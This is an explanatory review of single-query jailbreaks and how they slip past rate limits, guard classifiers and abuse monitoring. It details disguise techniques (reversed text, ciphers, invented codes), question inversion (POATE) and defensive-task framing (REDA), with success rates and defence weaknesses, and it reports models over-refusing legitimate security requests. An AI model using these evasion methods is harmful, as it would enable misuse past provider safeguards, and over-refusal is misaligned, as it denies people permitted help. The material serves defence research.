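# Single-Query Jailbreaks of Language Models and What They Mean for Rate Limits and Abuse Monitoring

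## Jailbreaks, queries and the controls that count them

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as those for working malware or instructions for building a weapon. A jailbreak is a request worded to get an answer that this training or another safeguard should have prevented. Some jailbreaks require long trial and error against the target model, but a single-query jailbreak gets the forbidden answer with one request.

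The number of tries a jailbreak needs matters to model operators because several common defences count requests. They cap how many requests an account may send, or add up its suspicious requests and act when the total gets high. These defences have far fewer requests to count when an attacker needs one try instead of forty.

Jailbreaks also differ in scope. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines a jailbreak as universal if the same added text draws prohibited answers to many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. A non-universal jailbreak works for one request or a few. Even a narrow jailbreak can have large consequences. In June 2026, after reports that researchers at Amazon and elsewhere had jailbroken the model Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it. The developer, Anthropic, then cut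 off all public access, though it described the jailbreak as narrow and non-universal. Anthropic has since restored the model.

### From request to answer

Suppose a public library offers its readers an assistant built on a commercial language model. The assistant recommends and discusses novels, but it must not reveal how they end. If a reader asks outright who the murderer is, the assistant should politely refuse.

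That refusal comes from training. The developer gives the model many questions of this kind and rewards refusals, until refusing becomes the likely response. The finished model has a learned tendency to refuse rather than a list of forbidden questions, and that tendency can be stronger for some wordings than for others.

Many providers therefore add a guard model, a separate classifier that reads requests, answers or both, and blocks or flags the harmful ones. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with two of them. An input classifier checks every request, immediately rejects the harmful ones and logs the incident. If a request gets through, an output classifier reads it together with the answer, and also blocks and logs harmful cases. At the library, the input classifier would stop the blunt question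 about the murderer. The output classifier might still catch a question that looked innocent, because the murderer's name is in the answer.

A guard needs a cutoff for what to block, and it will sometimes block harmless exchanges. Anthropic writes that it gave Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers a wide "safety margin", so a request must look very clearly safe to get through. This raises the false-positive rate, meaning that the classifiers block more people who were doing nothing wrong.

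When a guard blocks an exchange, it logs a flag marking the exchange as suspicious. A refusal from the model itself is ordinary output text, and it counts as evidence against the user only if a classifier or a later review identifies it.

Two further controls surround this core. One is a rate limit, which applies before the model processes anything. It caps the number of requests, or of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), that one account or address may use in a given time. The library might allow each reader sixty questions an hour, whether they ask about murderers or opening hours.

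Abuse monitoring is the provider's review of traffic, live or afterwards, to find and act on misuse. Microsoft describes how this works on Azure OpenAI, its service for renting OpenAI's models to businesses. Classifiers first label harmful content in requests and answers. Algorithms then score each customer's pattern of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional; "recurring jailbreak attempts" raise the score. By default, another AI model reviews a sample of the flagged material, and Microsoft employees step in when the model's confidence is too low. If the review confirms abuse, the customer gets an email and usually a chance to explain, and may eventually lose access. According to Microsoft's privacy documentation, the platform's content filters run while the service is processing a request, whereas the monitoring system looks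 for recurring content or behaviour.

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess a flagged account or conversation together with the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time, and OpenAI may extend a ban to the same person's other accounts.

### Four counts that go by one name

Researchers use the term "single query" loosely. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, define single-turn attacks as ones that succeed in a single query, but their experiments allow up to 80 requests for each harmful goal, depending on the family of attack. These fixed budgets are reasonable because they let attacks compete on equal terms. However, the definition could mislead someone concerned with rate limits, because four different numbers are involved.

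Jailbreaks differ in how many messages they use. A single-turn attack fits into one message, while a multi-turn attack spreads its purpose over several so that each looks harmless by itself. A multi-turn attack need not learn from the model's replies. *SEMA* (2026) presents an attack that writes all its messages beforehand and sends them in order, whatever the target model answers. The provider sees a longer conversation, but no adjustment to refusals.

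The number of attempts per goal is a separate count. A goal is one thing the attacker wants, such as the ending of a particular novel, and an attempt is one complete try at it, usually in a fresh conversation. Attempts matter because models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show that comparing attacks that made different numbers of attempts can be badly misleading. They re-examine an older comparison of two attacks on the model Llama 2, in which one had an attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer) of 89% and the other 31%. The first attack had drawn 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one for judgement, while the other had drawn only one. If a request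 has a 1% chance of working each time, the chance that it works at least once in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

Luo and Han's control runs also show that repeating a request, without any jailbreak, can greatly increase compliance from a weak model but has much less effect on a stronger one. They sent plain harmful requests to Vicuna, an open model from 2023, which complied with 58% of them within 5 tries and 98% within 80. On Claude Sonnet 4, a better-defended model from 2025, the same increase in tries raised the figure only from 5% to 9%.

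Another count is the number of requests that reach the target model, the deployed model from which the attacker wants the answer. Provider logs record this number. It includes every message of every attempt and any retries in between, and a test's query budget caps it for each goal. Published figures often give a different number. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack limited to ten turns, but after a refusal the attack can reword the message and resend it within the same turn. The attacker's transcript keeps only the version that worked, though the provider received them all. The budget matters more for some attacks than others. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that several multi-turn attacks lost much of their success when the cap fell from 50 requests to 10, but *Diagnose Before You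 Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 89.8% against open models with only 10.

Finally, an attacker may send requests to other models beforehand. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the wording on one model and uses it on another. The idea predates chatbots and is familiar from attacks on image classifiers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes an attacker of this kind, who has full access to a stand-in model and sends no queries to the real target while preparing. Li and colleagues did something similar with language models, collecting their attack strategies on a single open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The strategies worked about as well on several models from other developers. If the stand-in runs on the attacker's own computer, no provider has a record of the preparation. If it runs on another company's service, the record is in that company's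 logs, not those of the target's provider.

A single-query jailbreak, then, is one that succeeds with one request to the target model, without feedback from earlier refusals. Its first three counts all equal one. The fourth can be anything. The library makes the differences easy to see:

| What the reader does to learn one ending | Messages per conversation | Attempts | Requests to the library's model | Requests to other models |
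|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends one reworded question and gets the answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | any number |
| Sends the same question in 50 new conversations | 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Sends five messages written in advance, once | 5 | 1 | 5 | any number |
| Starts a five-message conversation three times, changing it after each failure | 5 | 3 | 15 | 0 |

A wording that works one time in five can be a single-query jailbreak for a fifth of its users, while the others will meet a refusal first. A provider would want to know the wording's success rate on the first attempt, which a headline figure computed over dozens of attempts does not give.

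### Two readers after the same ending

An iterative attack sends many requests and uses each reply to improve the next. A reader at the library might first ask a blunt question, which the input classifier blocks. The second question is vaguer, but the model declines to answer it. The reader, or more likely a program acting for them, studies the refusal, changes a phrase and tries again, until the twelfth version works.

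By then the library's provider has a record of a dozen near-duplicate requests for the same fact about the same novel. Eleven of them failed, and some of those were flagged. If a program sent them, they probably arrived in a burst, much faster than a person types. The provider can use this evidence without knowing why the twelfth wording worked, or even that it did. A strict enough rate limit would have slowed the reader down, and a monitor that added up the flags could have suspended the account at the sixth or seventh try, before the leak.

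A second reader already has a question that works, either from a friend or from testing it on a model at home. This reader sends it once, reads the murderer's name and leaves. The provider's log contains one request and one answer, with no refusals or near-duplicates from this account, and the reader has used one of the sixty questions allowed that hour. A control that relies on these counts can't distinguish this visit from an ordinary one.

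The second reader can still be detected, because the exchange passed through the service and its content is as incriminating as the first reader's twelfth exchange. An output classifier may recognise the murderer's name and block the answer, in which case the jailbreak has failed. Or a reviewer may find the exchange later, if the provider keeps the text. But no earlier exchanges led up to this one, so the provider had no chance to act before the harmful answer existed.

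### The assumption of visible failure

Controls that count queries are based on the assumption that an attacker must fail several times before succeeding, and that a safeguard will register those failures as suspicious.

Providers' published rules openly rely on counting suspicious requests. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk under its rules for businesses that build on its models. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high thresholds gets errors and a warning email, and loses access to the model if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. Microsoft's *Use Risks & Safety monitoring in Azure OpenAI Studio (preview)* describes a dashboard, offered to Azure customers, that identified potentially abusive users from behaviour that had "resulted in blocked content". A user whose requests all went through would presumably not have appeared there. Clymer and colleagues'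 hypothetical developer suspends an account after repeated suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans them.

There is a decent reason to wait for repeated odd requests before acting. One is weak evidence of abuse, since people ask strange things out of curiosity or by accident, and a service that banned everyone who did so once would lose many legitimate users. Waiting for repetition helps separate persistent users from the merely curious, with little inconvenience to the curious.

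Some controls can act without waiting for a second violation. OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs extra checks, and it can block an end user outright after a single violation that it identifies with high confidence. On ChatGPT, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and bans people for egregious behaviour in "a very limited set of circumstances". These measures depend on detecting the first violation, and a jailbreak that has got past the model's training may or may not get past the classifier as well.

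Clymer and colleagues give the assumption its clearest form, because they put a price on failure. Their paper sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level, and the argument runs on time. Let Q be the number of harmful requests that a novice would make per day with an unguarded assistant, so that r requests take r/Q days. Let E(r) be the extra time spent evading safeguards to get those r requests answered. If p₀ is the novice's chance of causing harm after a given time without safeguards, and p₁ the chance with them, then

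p₁(r/Q + E(r)) = p₀(r/Q).

Safeguards delay the novice by E(r) but don't change the novice's eventual chances. Bans count as added time. When hired testers do something that would have got an account banned, the evaluators tell them so and add the time it would take to get a new one. This works well if evasion means weeks of blocked requests and lost accounts. But if the novice has a universal jailbreak that works on the first request, E(r) shrinks towards the time it takes to find the wording and paste it in.

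Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument is hard to make when a few requests can do significant harm. The library's rule is an extreme case, since one sentence can reveal the murderer. But Clymer and colleagues model projects that take a novice at least two weeks and involve many questions. The novice has to keep coming back, so even a jailbreak wording that always works leaves a series of exchanges that a monitor could compare.

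## Requests disguised as reversed or encoded text

The library's second reader arrived with a question that already worked. The reader could have made it by disguising a request so that the safeguards do not recognise it. Written backwards, "Who is the murderer" becomes "reredrum eht si ohW". Shifting every letter three places along the alphabet gives "Zkr lv wkh pxughuhu".

A disguised request works only if the safeguards fail to recognise the question and the target model can still restore it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that smuggle instructions into a model's input, describes this kind of disguise as exploiting "the gap between what defenses inspect and what the model can read". Making the question harder to recognise also tends to make it harder to restore. Reversing only the order of the words ("murderer the is Who") hides very little, since a filter can still find "murderer".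 A newly invented code hides every word, but the model may fail to decode it and reply with nonsense. Attackers therefore usually add instructions for restoring the text.

When only the question is disguised, the library's output classifier can still catch the plain-English answer. In some cipher attacks the model also replies in code, which hides the answer from the classifier.

### FlipAttack and the left-to-right hypothesis

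*FlipAttack* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that reverses a harmful request and needs one query to get it answered. Language models learn by predicting each token from the ones before it, so Liu and colleagues supposed that they understand a sentence from left to right. They expected clutter at the start of a sentence to confuse a model more than clutter at the end, because an early misreading would affect how it understands the rest.

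Liu and colleagues wanted clutter that the target model could easily remove, so they made it out of the sentence itself. They moved the rest of the sentence to the left of its first letter, then did the same with each following letter until the whole sentence was backwards. They also tried reversing only the order of the words, reversing only the letters within each word, and a variant of the full reversal. The attack also includes instructions for restoring the text, which range from a bare request to a longer version with worked examples.

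To test the reading hypothesis, they measured perplexity, which expresses how much a text surprises a model. For a text of n tokens x₁, …, xₙ it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the earlier ones. A perplexity of 75 means that the model was, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it had to pick from 75 equally likely ones. Liu and colleagues took 100 harmless prompts and added a string of random characters, as long as the prompt, either after it or before it. Averaged over three language models and four guard models, perplexity was 75 for the clean prompts, 477 with the noise on the right and 816 with the noise on the left. All seven models showed the same order.

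This is weaker evidence than it seems. Models of this type calculate each token's probability from earlier tokens only, so noise after a sentence cannot affect the sentence's own probabilities, and the rise in perplexity from 75 to 477 must come from the noise itself. Noise before the sentence can make it harder to predict, and apparently does, but that nearly follows from how the models are built. Besides, perplexity measures how predictable a text is, and a model can predict text it does not understand.

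In the same paper, Liu and colleagues computed the perplexity of harmful requests in various disguises, on the theory that guards are unfamiliar with high-perplexity text and will miss it. Reversed requests averaged 810, plain ones 50 and Morse code 12, so they concluded that Morse is a poor disguise. But guards surely don't read Morse better than plain English. Morse scores low because it has so few symbols that the next one is easy to predict. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two of the same guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, and neither blocked more than 2 in 100 harmful requests written in true ciphers.

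FlipAttack worked well on the models of 2023 and 2024. Liu and colleagues tested it on 520 harmful requests and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The attack succeeded on average 79% of the time across eight models, compared with 57% for the best of 15 rival attacks. Its success rate was 88% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where no rival exceeded 21%, but only 27.5% on Llama 3.1 405B. Five guard models missed an average of 98% of the disguised prompts.

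These runs put the instructions in the system prompt, the message an operator uses to set up an assistant. A library reader could not write there, but the average fell only to 76% when everything went into the user's message. In Luo and Han's retest, which included newer models and allowed up to 36 queries per goal, FlipAttack still reached 80% on GPT-4o but never succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.

### One query, after a search

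FlipAttack counts as a single-query attack because it sent each of the 520 requests to the target model once. However, the settings differed between models. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo received requests in reversed word order with the simplest instructions, while GPT-4o received fully reversed sentences with the most detailed instructions.

The paper lists these pairings without giving a rule for choosing them. It does report trials of ten settings on each of the eight models: the four ways of reversing text, each with and without a request to work step by step, plus two fuller sets of instructions. The published percentages are consistent with running each setting on all 520 requests, which would mean about 5,200 requests to each model. Liu and colleagues mention no separate set of requests for choosing the settings, so the final rates may slightly overstate the attack's success.

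The best single method of reversing text had an average success rate of 66% across all the models, and tailoring the settings to each model added up to 13 percentage points. An attacker targeting one of the eight models tested can take the best settings from the paper. On a new model, the attacker has to either accept worse odds or experiment, and experimenting on the target leaves a record with its provider.

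### A rival explanation: distance in meaning

In *Alphabet Index Mapping*, Husain (2025) offers a different explanation for why FlipAttack works. On this view, safeguards react to text that resembles known harmful requests. A disguise should therefore succeed more often the further it moves a request from its original meaning, as long as the model can still decode it.

Husain measured the distance between the original and disguised requests with embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which is 1 when they point the same way. Over the same 520 requests, reversed word order had an average similarity of 0.88 to the original, and reversed letters about 0.75. Husain then designed a disguise to increase the distance. It replaces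 each letter with its place in the alphabet, so the library reader's "Who" becomes 23:8:15. Its similarity was 0.69, and it succeeded on 47 of 50 requests to GPT-4, only three more than the 44 Husain reports for FlipAttack.

If reversal works because the model reads left to right, a disguise has to disturb the start of the text, and a code that keeps the letters in order should do worse than reversal. Husain's numbered letters stay in order but did at least as well as reversal, which suggests that GPT-4's weakness was not specific to reversed text.

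Husain's own variants contradict the distance hypothesis, which implies that two disguises equally far from the original should succeed equally often. Reversing the order of the numbered words and reversing the numbers within each word both gave a similarity of 0.68, but the first succeeded on 47 requests and the second on only 38. Husain attributes the lower figure to harder decoding, but that ought to produce misreadings, and all 12 failures were refusals. FlipAttack's results also fit the hypothesis poorly, since reversed word order stays closest to the original and had the highest average success of the four ways of reversing text. The distances also come from a separate embedding model, so they are only a proxy for how GPT-4 represents the text.

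Distance from known bad examples may well help a request get past a filter that compares it with them. Neither hypothesis explains much about what the target model does after it restores the text, which is when those 12 refusals happened.

### Why capability cuts both ways

A model must recover the original text of a disguised request before it can answer it. Liu and colleagues therefore asked their eight models to turn reversed harmless prompts back into ordinary text. They scored how closely the results matched the originals, first without worked examples and then with them.

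| Model | Match without examples | Match with examples | FlipAttack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.5% | 99.7% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 95% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 99% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 79% | 91% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 81% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 53% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 45% | 90% | 27.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5% | 39% | 94% |

The strong models at the top fit the expectation, but Mixtral gave harmful answers to 94% of the requests even though it could barely restore any of them. It probably did so because its task was easier. Its instructions included worked examples cut from the request itself, which left pieces of the request in plain text. GPT-3.5 Turbo, another weaker model, could also read part of the disguised request because only the word order was reversed and each word was intact.

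A cruder count, which only looks for stock refusal phrases, scored the attack on Llama 3.1 as 84% successful. That method agrees poorly with human judges, but the gap between the two counts suggests that Llama often lost track of the request without refusing it.

A model that decodes a disguised request well may also detect that the request is harmful. Asking the model to work step by step raised FlipAttack's success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 17 points, but cut it to almost zero on GPT-4o mini. Liu and colleagues suggest that spelling out the steps can lead a model to detect that the task is harmful.

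Earlier work on ciphers had already shown that a more capable model can be less safe. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in conversations written in Morse code and in the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter three places in the alphabet. GPT-3.5 gave no usable answers in either, so it was safe only because it couldn't use the ciphers. GPT-4 gave usable answers 86% of the time in Morse and 94% in Caesar. On questions about crime, 55% of its Morse answers and 73% of its Caesar answers were unsafe.

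Yuan and colleagues also tested a condition in which the prompt mentioned a cipher but all the text was in plain language. GPT-4 still gave unsafe answers 71% of the time, compared with 1% when the prompt included sample unsafe answers but did not mention a cipher. Unreadable text therefore cannot be the whole explanation, since merely pretending that the conversation was in code had much the same effect.

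*Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) gives the clearest example of the balance between restoring a disguised request and recognising it as harmful. Huang and colleagues taught models an invented code within the prompt and varied how many of the 26 letters it replaced. Two small models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, read the request and refused when the code replaced few letters, and produced nonsense when it replaced nearly all of them. The attack worked best in between, and stronger models were most vulnerable to harder codes. Huang and colleagues propose that the attack works through "computational overload", in which translation takes up so much of a model's capacity that it judges the request less well. The more common view is that safety training never covered such text.

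Their attack succeeded on 86% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with up to 20 tries per request. On every model, repeated tries more than doubled the success rate of a single try. The attack was also conspicuous because each prompt was 25,000 to 50,000 tokens long, compared with about 300 for FlipAttack. A rate limit that counts tokens could therefore catch even one such prompt.

### Where disguises stand in 2026

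The strongest models now have little trouble with most codes. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested Claude models on science questions under 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers. The small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33% of its usual score on average, while Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to maximum, lost 8%. Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that Haiku could not. Failing to decode a request therefore offers the strongest models little protection, and their safety depends on recognising what the user is asking for.

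Language models seem to have become much better at resisting disguised requests. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) applied six fixed disguises to 7,826 harmful requests, or nearly 47,000 attempts per model. The disguises included encodings, ciphers, split-up requests and some role-play. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed that the answer was harmful. There were 80 successes against Claude Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 against Fable 5 (0.04%). Even if all 80 came from a single disguise, that disguise would have worked about 1% of the time. An iterative attack in the same study succeeded on 8.5% of the requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5.

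A low success rate is harder to interpret in a weak model. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three disguises succeeded 1.3% of the time on average against five small open models with no added defence. Shifting each letter by 13 places worked on none of them. The highest rate, 9% on one model, came from deleting the vowels, which leaves text fairly easy to read. Some of these models may have been safe because they could not follow the code.

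Invented ciphers are a less settled problem than familiar ones. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, tested them on commercial models with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Older and smaller models produced gibberish, and some newer ones gave harmful answers. GPT-5.5 could converse in the cipher but mostly refused harmful requests, replying in the same cipher. Each result rests on only five samples, so the percentages mean little, but the contrast between gibberish and coded refusal is informative. With reasoning on, the models wrote the request out in plain English before answering, and the attack failed. Rivasseau therefore recommends making reasoning mandatory, and notes that Anthropic's Fable 5 returns an error if a customer tries to turn it off.

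Guard models are often smaller than the models they protect, and a guard may miss a disguised request either because it cannot decode it or because it decodes it but does not flag it. More safety training could fix only the second fault. To try to tell the two apart, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate harmful from harmless plain text using the guards' internal activity, then applied it to disguised text. With one light disguise, 7 or 8 of every 100 harmful requests got past the guard even though the probe could detect the harmful content from the guard's internal activity. With true ciphers, the probe gave no usable results, so it remains unknown whether the guards decoded those requests.

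A more capable guard does not reliably stop these attacks. When Huang and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet guard another copy of itself, the success rate of their invented codes fell by only 10 percentage points. Guards at deployed services can do better. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Anthropic's classifier blocked nearly all attempts for most of the 28 jailbreaks. Some complex ciphers got through, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third.

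A safeguard can also try to undo the disguise before checking the request. *DecipherGuard* (2025) describes a layer that tries every alphabet shift, picks the result that looks most like English and passes it to the guard. This works only for disguises the defender has anticipated.

Detecting the disguise itself may be easier. Reversed words are not in a model's vocabulary, so they break into more tokens. Liu and colleagues found that reversing the letters lengthened the average request from 14 tokens to 31. *Broken-Token* (2025) uses the number of characters per token to separate reversed and encoded text from ordinary writing, and found a clear difference across nearly 20,000 examples of each kind.

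Liu and colleagues were pessimistic about a similar filter based on perplexity, which lowered FlipAttack's success rate by only about 7 percentage points while rejecting 4% of harmless prompts. But they had also reversed half of the harmless prompts, because they wanted the filter to catch harm rather than reversal. With a stricter cutoff, one guard rejected 99% of the harmful prompts and 50% of the harmless ones, presumably the reversed half. A library could accept that, since few of its readers would write their requests backwards.

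## Questions turned into their opposites

An attacker can use ordinary English to ask for the opposite of what they want, such as advice on preventing a crime, which the model may freely give. The forbidden content then appears in the answer as a contrast. A filter that looks for backwards or encoded text doesn't detect this kind of request.

A reader at the library could ask the assistant how to review a novel without spoiling it, and the assistant should help with that. In the same message, the reader could also ask for an example of the opposite, to make the difference clear. The opposite is a review that gives away the ending, so an assistant that writes one will name the murderer even though the reader never asked who it was.

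*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) calls a jailbreak "semantic" if it reads as fluent text with ordinary perplexity and contains no short passage that a filter could delete to make it harmless. An inverted question meets the first condition but arguably not the second. If the library deleted the request for a contrast, only a harmless question about reviewing would remain. Knowing when to delete it is difficult because teachers and reviewers often ask for contrasting examples.

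### POATE

In *Turning Logic Against Itself*, Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych (2025) automated question inversion in an attack called POATE. GPT-3.5 Turbo, guided by 32 worked examples, turns each harmful request into its opposite, and the small open model Mistral 7B adds the request for a contrast. The prompt ends with a request for detail.

Sachdeva and colleagues took 50 harmful requests from each of three public test sets: AdvBench, XSTest and MaliciousInstructions. They counted an answer as harmful only if both GPT-4 and one of the authors judged it harmful. Against GPT-4o, the POATE attack succeeded on 74% of the AdvBench requests, 58% of those from XSTest and 86% of those from MaliciousInstructions. Its average success rate across five models, none newer than 2024, was 57%. With 50 requests per set, chance could move a single figure by about 14 percentage points either way. The best rival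 attack did equally well on GPT-4o but never succeeded on three of the other four models.

In its opening example, the paper reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, refused 98% of plain requests and 28% of inverted ones. These figures are 100% minus the attack success rates on AdvBench (2% and 72%), so "refusal" seems to include any reply that the judges did not find harmful. In one such reply, to a request for contrasting advice on vandalism, Llama 3.1 8B listed the legal consequences and suggested art or sport instead. The larger Llama 3.1 70B gave practical tips.

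Larger models were generally more vulnerable than smaller ones from the same family, by 8 to 12 percentage points on average, depending on the test set. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at following instructions and working out what the contrast should contain. As with ciphers, a weak model may be safe because it fails to understand the prompt.

POATE did worst on requests about physical harm, with an average success rate of 21%, compared with 72% for fraud. Some of these failures probably came from the attacker's own tools. When asked to invert a question about killing someone, GPT-3.5 wrote one about preventing "harm" in general, whose opposite could be almost anything. On XSTest, which has many short questions about violence, 22% of the inversions lost the original meaning. Inversions written by people did about 12 points better there, but 18 points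 worse on AdvBench.

### One request or two

POATE is a single-turn attack, but it may need two tries. The first prompt asks for a contrast and names the forbidden act. If GPT-4 judges the reply harmless, the attack sends a second prompt that doesn't name the act, so the target model has to infer the opposite. The library reader would first ask for a contrasting review that reveals the murderer and, if refused, ask only for a contrasting review.

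The decision to send the second version depends on the reply to the first, so POATE achieves a single-query jailbreak only when the first version works. Sachdeva and colleagues report that about 79% of the successes came from the first version, averaged over models and test sets. Multiplying each success rate by the corresponding share gives a rough estimate of how often one request was enough:

| Model | Success within two requests | Estimated success on the first |
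|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 44% |
| Phi-3 mini | 58% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51% | 36% |
| Llama 2 7B | 37% | 31% |

The average falls from 57% to about 45%. Sachdeva and colleagues tried the vaguer version only where the first version had failed, so it might do better or worse if an attacker sent it first.

Preparing the inverted question can leave traces too. Sachdeva and colleagues used GPT-3.5 through Microsoft's Azure service to write the inversions, so they had to send it each harmful request in plain words. An attacker who writes the inversion by hand leaves no such record.

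### A defensive task as cover

*Jailbreaking?* (Zheng, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes the harmful content part of a defensive task. Its Reverse Embedded Defense Attack (REDA) asks the target model to explain a danger, give an example and then propose countermeasures. In the library example, the assistant would play a moderator who protects readers from spoilers, and would describe the spoiler before suggesting ways to stop it from spreading.

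REDA sends one request per goal and does not adjust it after a refusal. On 120 harmful questions, it succeeded between 84% and 99% of the time against seven models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. When asked plainly, the same questions succeeded at most 9% of the time.

The defensive task explains only part of this success. Each prompt also contains four worked examples in which a model answers similar requests in the desired form. Without them, success on Llama 3.1 fell from 84% to 9%. When the examples were chosen at random, instead of by how many words they shared with the request, it was 55%. Zheng and colleagues also rewrote each question as a statement, so that "who is the murderer" becomes something like "the murderer's identity". Skipping that step also reduced success on Llama 3.1 to 55%. On GPT-3.5, however, the defensive task worked 85% of the time without the examples or the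 rewriting.

The examples came from a collection of 260 that Zheng and colleagues had built beforehand, with answers written by ChatGPT. The single request to the target model therefore followed at least 260 requests to OpenAI's service. An attacker needs to build such a collection only once, and anyone with a copy can skip the work.

There are competing explanations of why models are more likely to answer harmful requests when the stated purpose is defensive. Zheng and colleagues measured attention, which is how strongly a model draws on each word of the prompt as it writes. Words such as "preventing" ranked high, and the researchers concluded that the model had shifted its focus to defence. This is weak evidence, since a prompt full of words about prevention would probably produce that pattern whether or not the model refused.

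*Sugar-Coated Poison* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) proposes instead that a model pays less and less attention to its instructions as it writes harmless text. The paper's attack also starts from the opposite of a harmful request and gets the model to write a lot of harmless material first. Fading attention could help explain POATE, where the permitted half usually comes first, but it fits REDA poorly, because REDA asks for the harmful content before the countermeasures.

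### Answers that are half safe

An inverted question produces an answer that mixes permitted and forbidden material, which makes it hard to score. Sachdeva and colleagues had GPT-4 rate GPT-4o's answers for harm from 1 to 5, and the average was 1.53. When they extracted the harmful parts of 30 answers by hand and had those parts rated separately, the average was about 4.0. The safe material had apparently lowered GPT-4's ratings of the full answers, and a classifier that reads answers in a deployed service could underrate harm in the same way.

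Zheng and colleagues avoided the problem by deleting the countermeasures before their judge model read the answers. This is a fair way to test for harmful content, but their success rates do not show whether a safeguard reading the whole answer would have caught it.

As with FlipAttack, checking only for refusal phrases can greatly overstate an attack's success. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a rival attack on Qwen 2 scored 100% by that check but 0% when a judge model evaluated the content. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also reports that plain harmful requests sent repeatedly scored 100% by refusal phrases but 50% by content.

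Judges can also be too strict. One answer that Sachdeva and colleagues count as harmful explains that car thieves look for unlocked doors, which any leaflet on preventing car theft might mention. Advice on prevention usually has to describe the thing to prevent, and a yes-or-no verdict does not show whether an answer gave more detail than it needed to.

Refusing defensive questions on suspicion would hurt many honest users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting replies that gave only generic advice as refusals. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off a computer's weak points. They also refused 30.5% of requests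 that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others.

Explaining the purpose did not help the students. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation or the competition, and 11.6% of those that did not. The two groups may have involved different tasks, so the researchers also removed these statements from the first group of requests and resubmitted them. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate claims of permission with jailbreaks.

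Taken together with POATE's results, this suggests that models of that generation were poor at telling defensive from harmful purposes in either direction.

### Two defences and an untested cost

Sachdeva and colleagues also propose two defences, both of which add instructions for the target model to reason about a request before answering. With Intent-Aware Chain-of-Thought, the model splits the request into parts, checks each for harmful intent and refuses if it finds any. With Reverse Thinking Chain-of-Thought, it starts from the answer it might give and considers how someone could misuse it.

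In the library, the first defence should identify the request for a contrasting review as a separate part with a forbidden purpose. The second should lead the assistant to imagine the finished comparison and see that it would contain the murderer's name.

Intent-Aware reasoning cut POATE's average success rate from 57% to 4%, a reduction of about 93%. Reverse Thinking cut it to 3%, a reduction of about 95%. A general reminder to respond responsibly lowered it to 32%, and a perplexity filter made no difference. SmoothLLM, which makes random changes to several copies of a request and goes by the majority of the replies, cut the success rate by 81% on the four open models. It stopped every attack on Llama 3.1, doing slightly better there than either new defence.

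The test favoured the new defences somewhat. Intent-Aware reasoning explicitly forbids "opposing content", which tailors it to the paper's own attack, POATE, and the paper does not try to rewrite POATE to get around it. Intent-Aware reasoning also stopped most of the other attacks tested. The clear exception was Puzzler, which hints at its goal without stating it and succeeded about as often on Gemma 2 with the defence as without. Reverse Thinking roughly halved Puzzler's success on that model, perhaps because a harmful answer is easier to recognise than a hidden intention.

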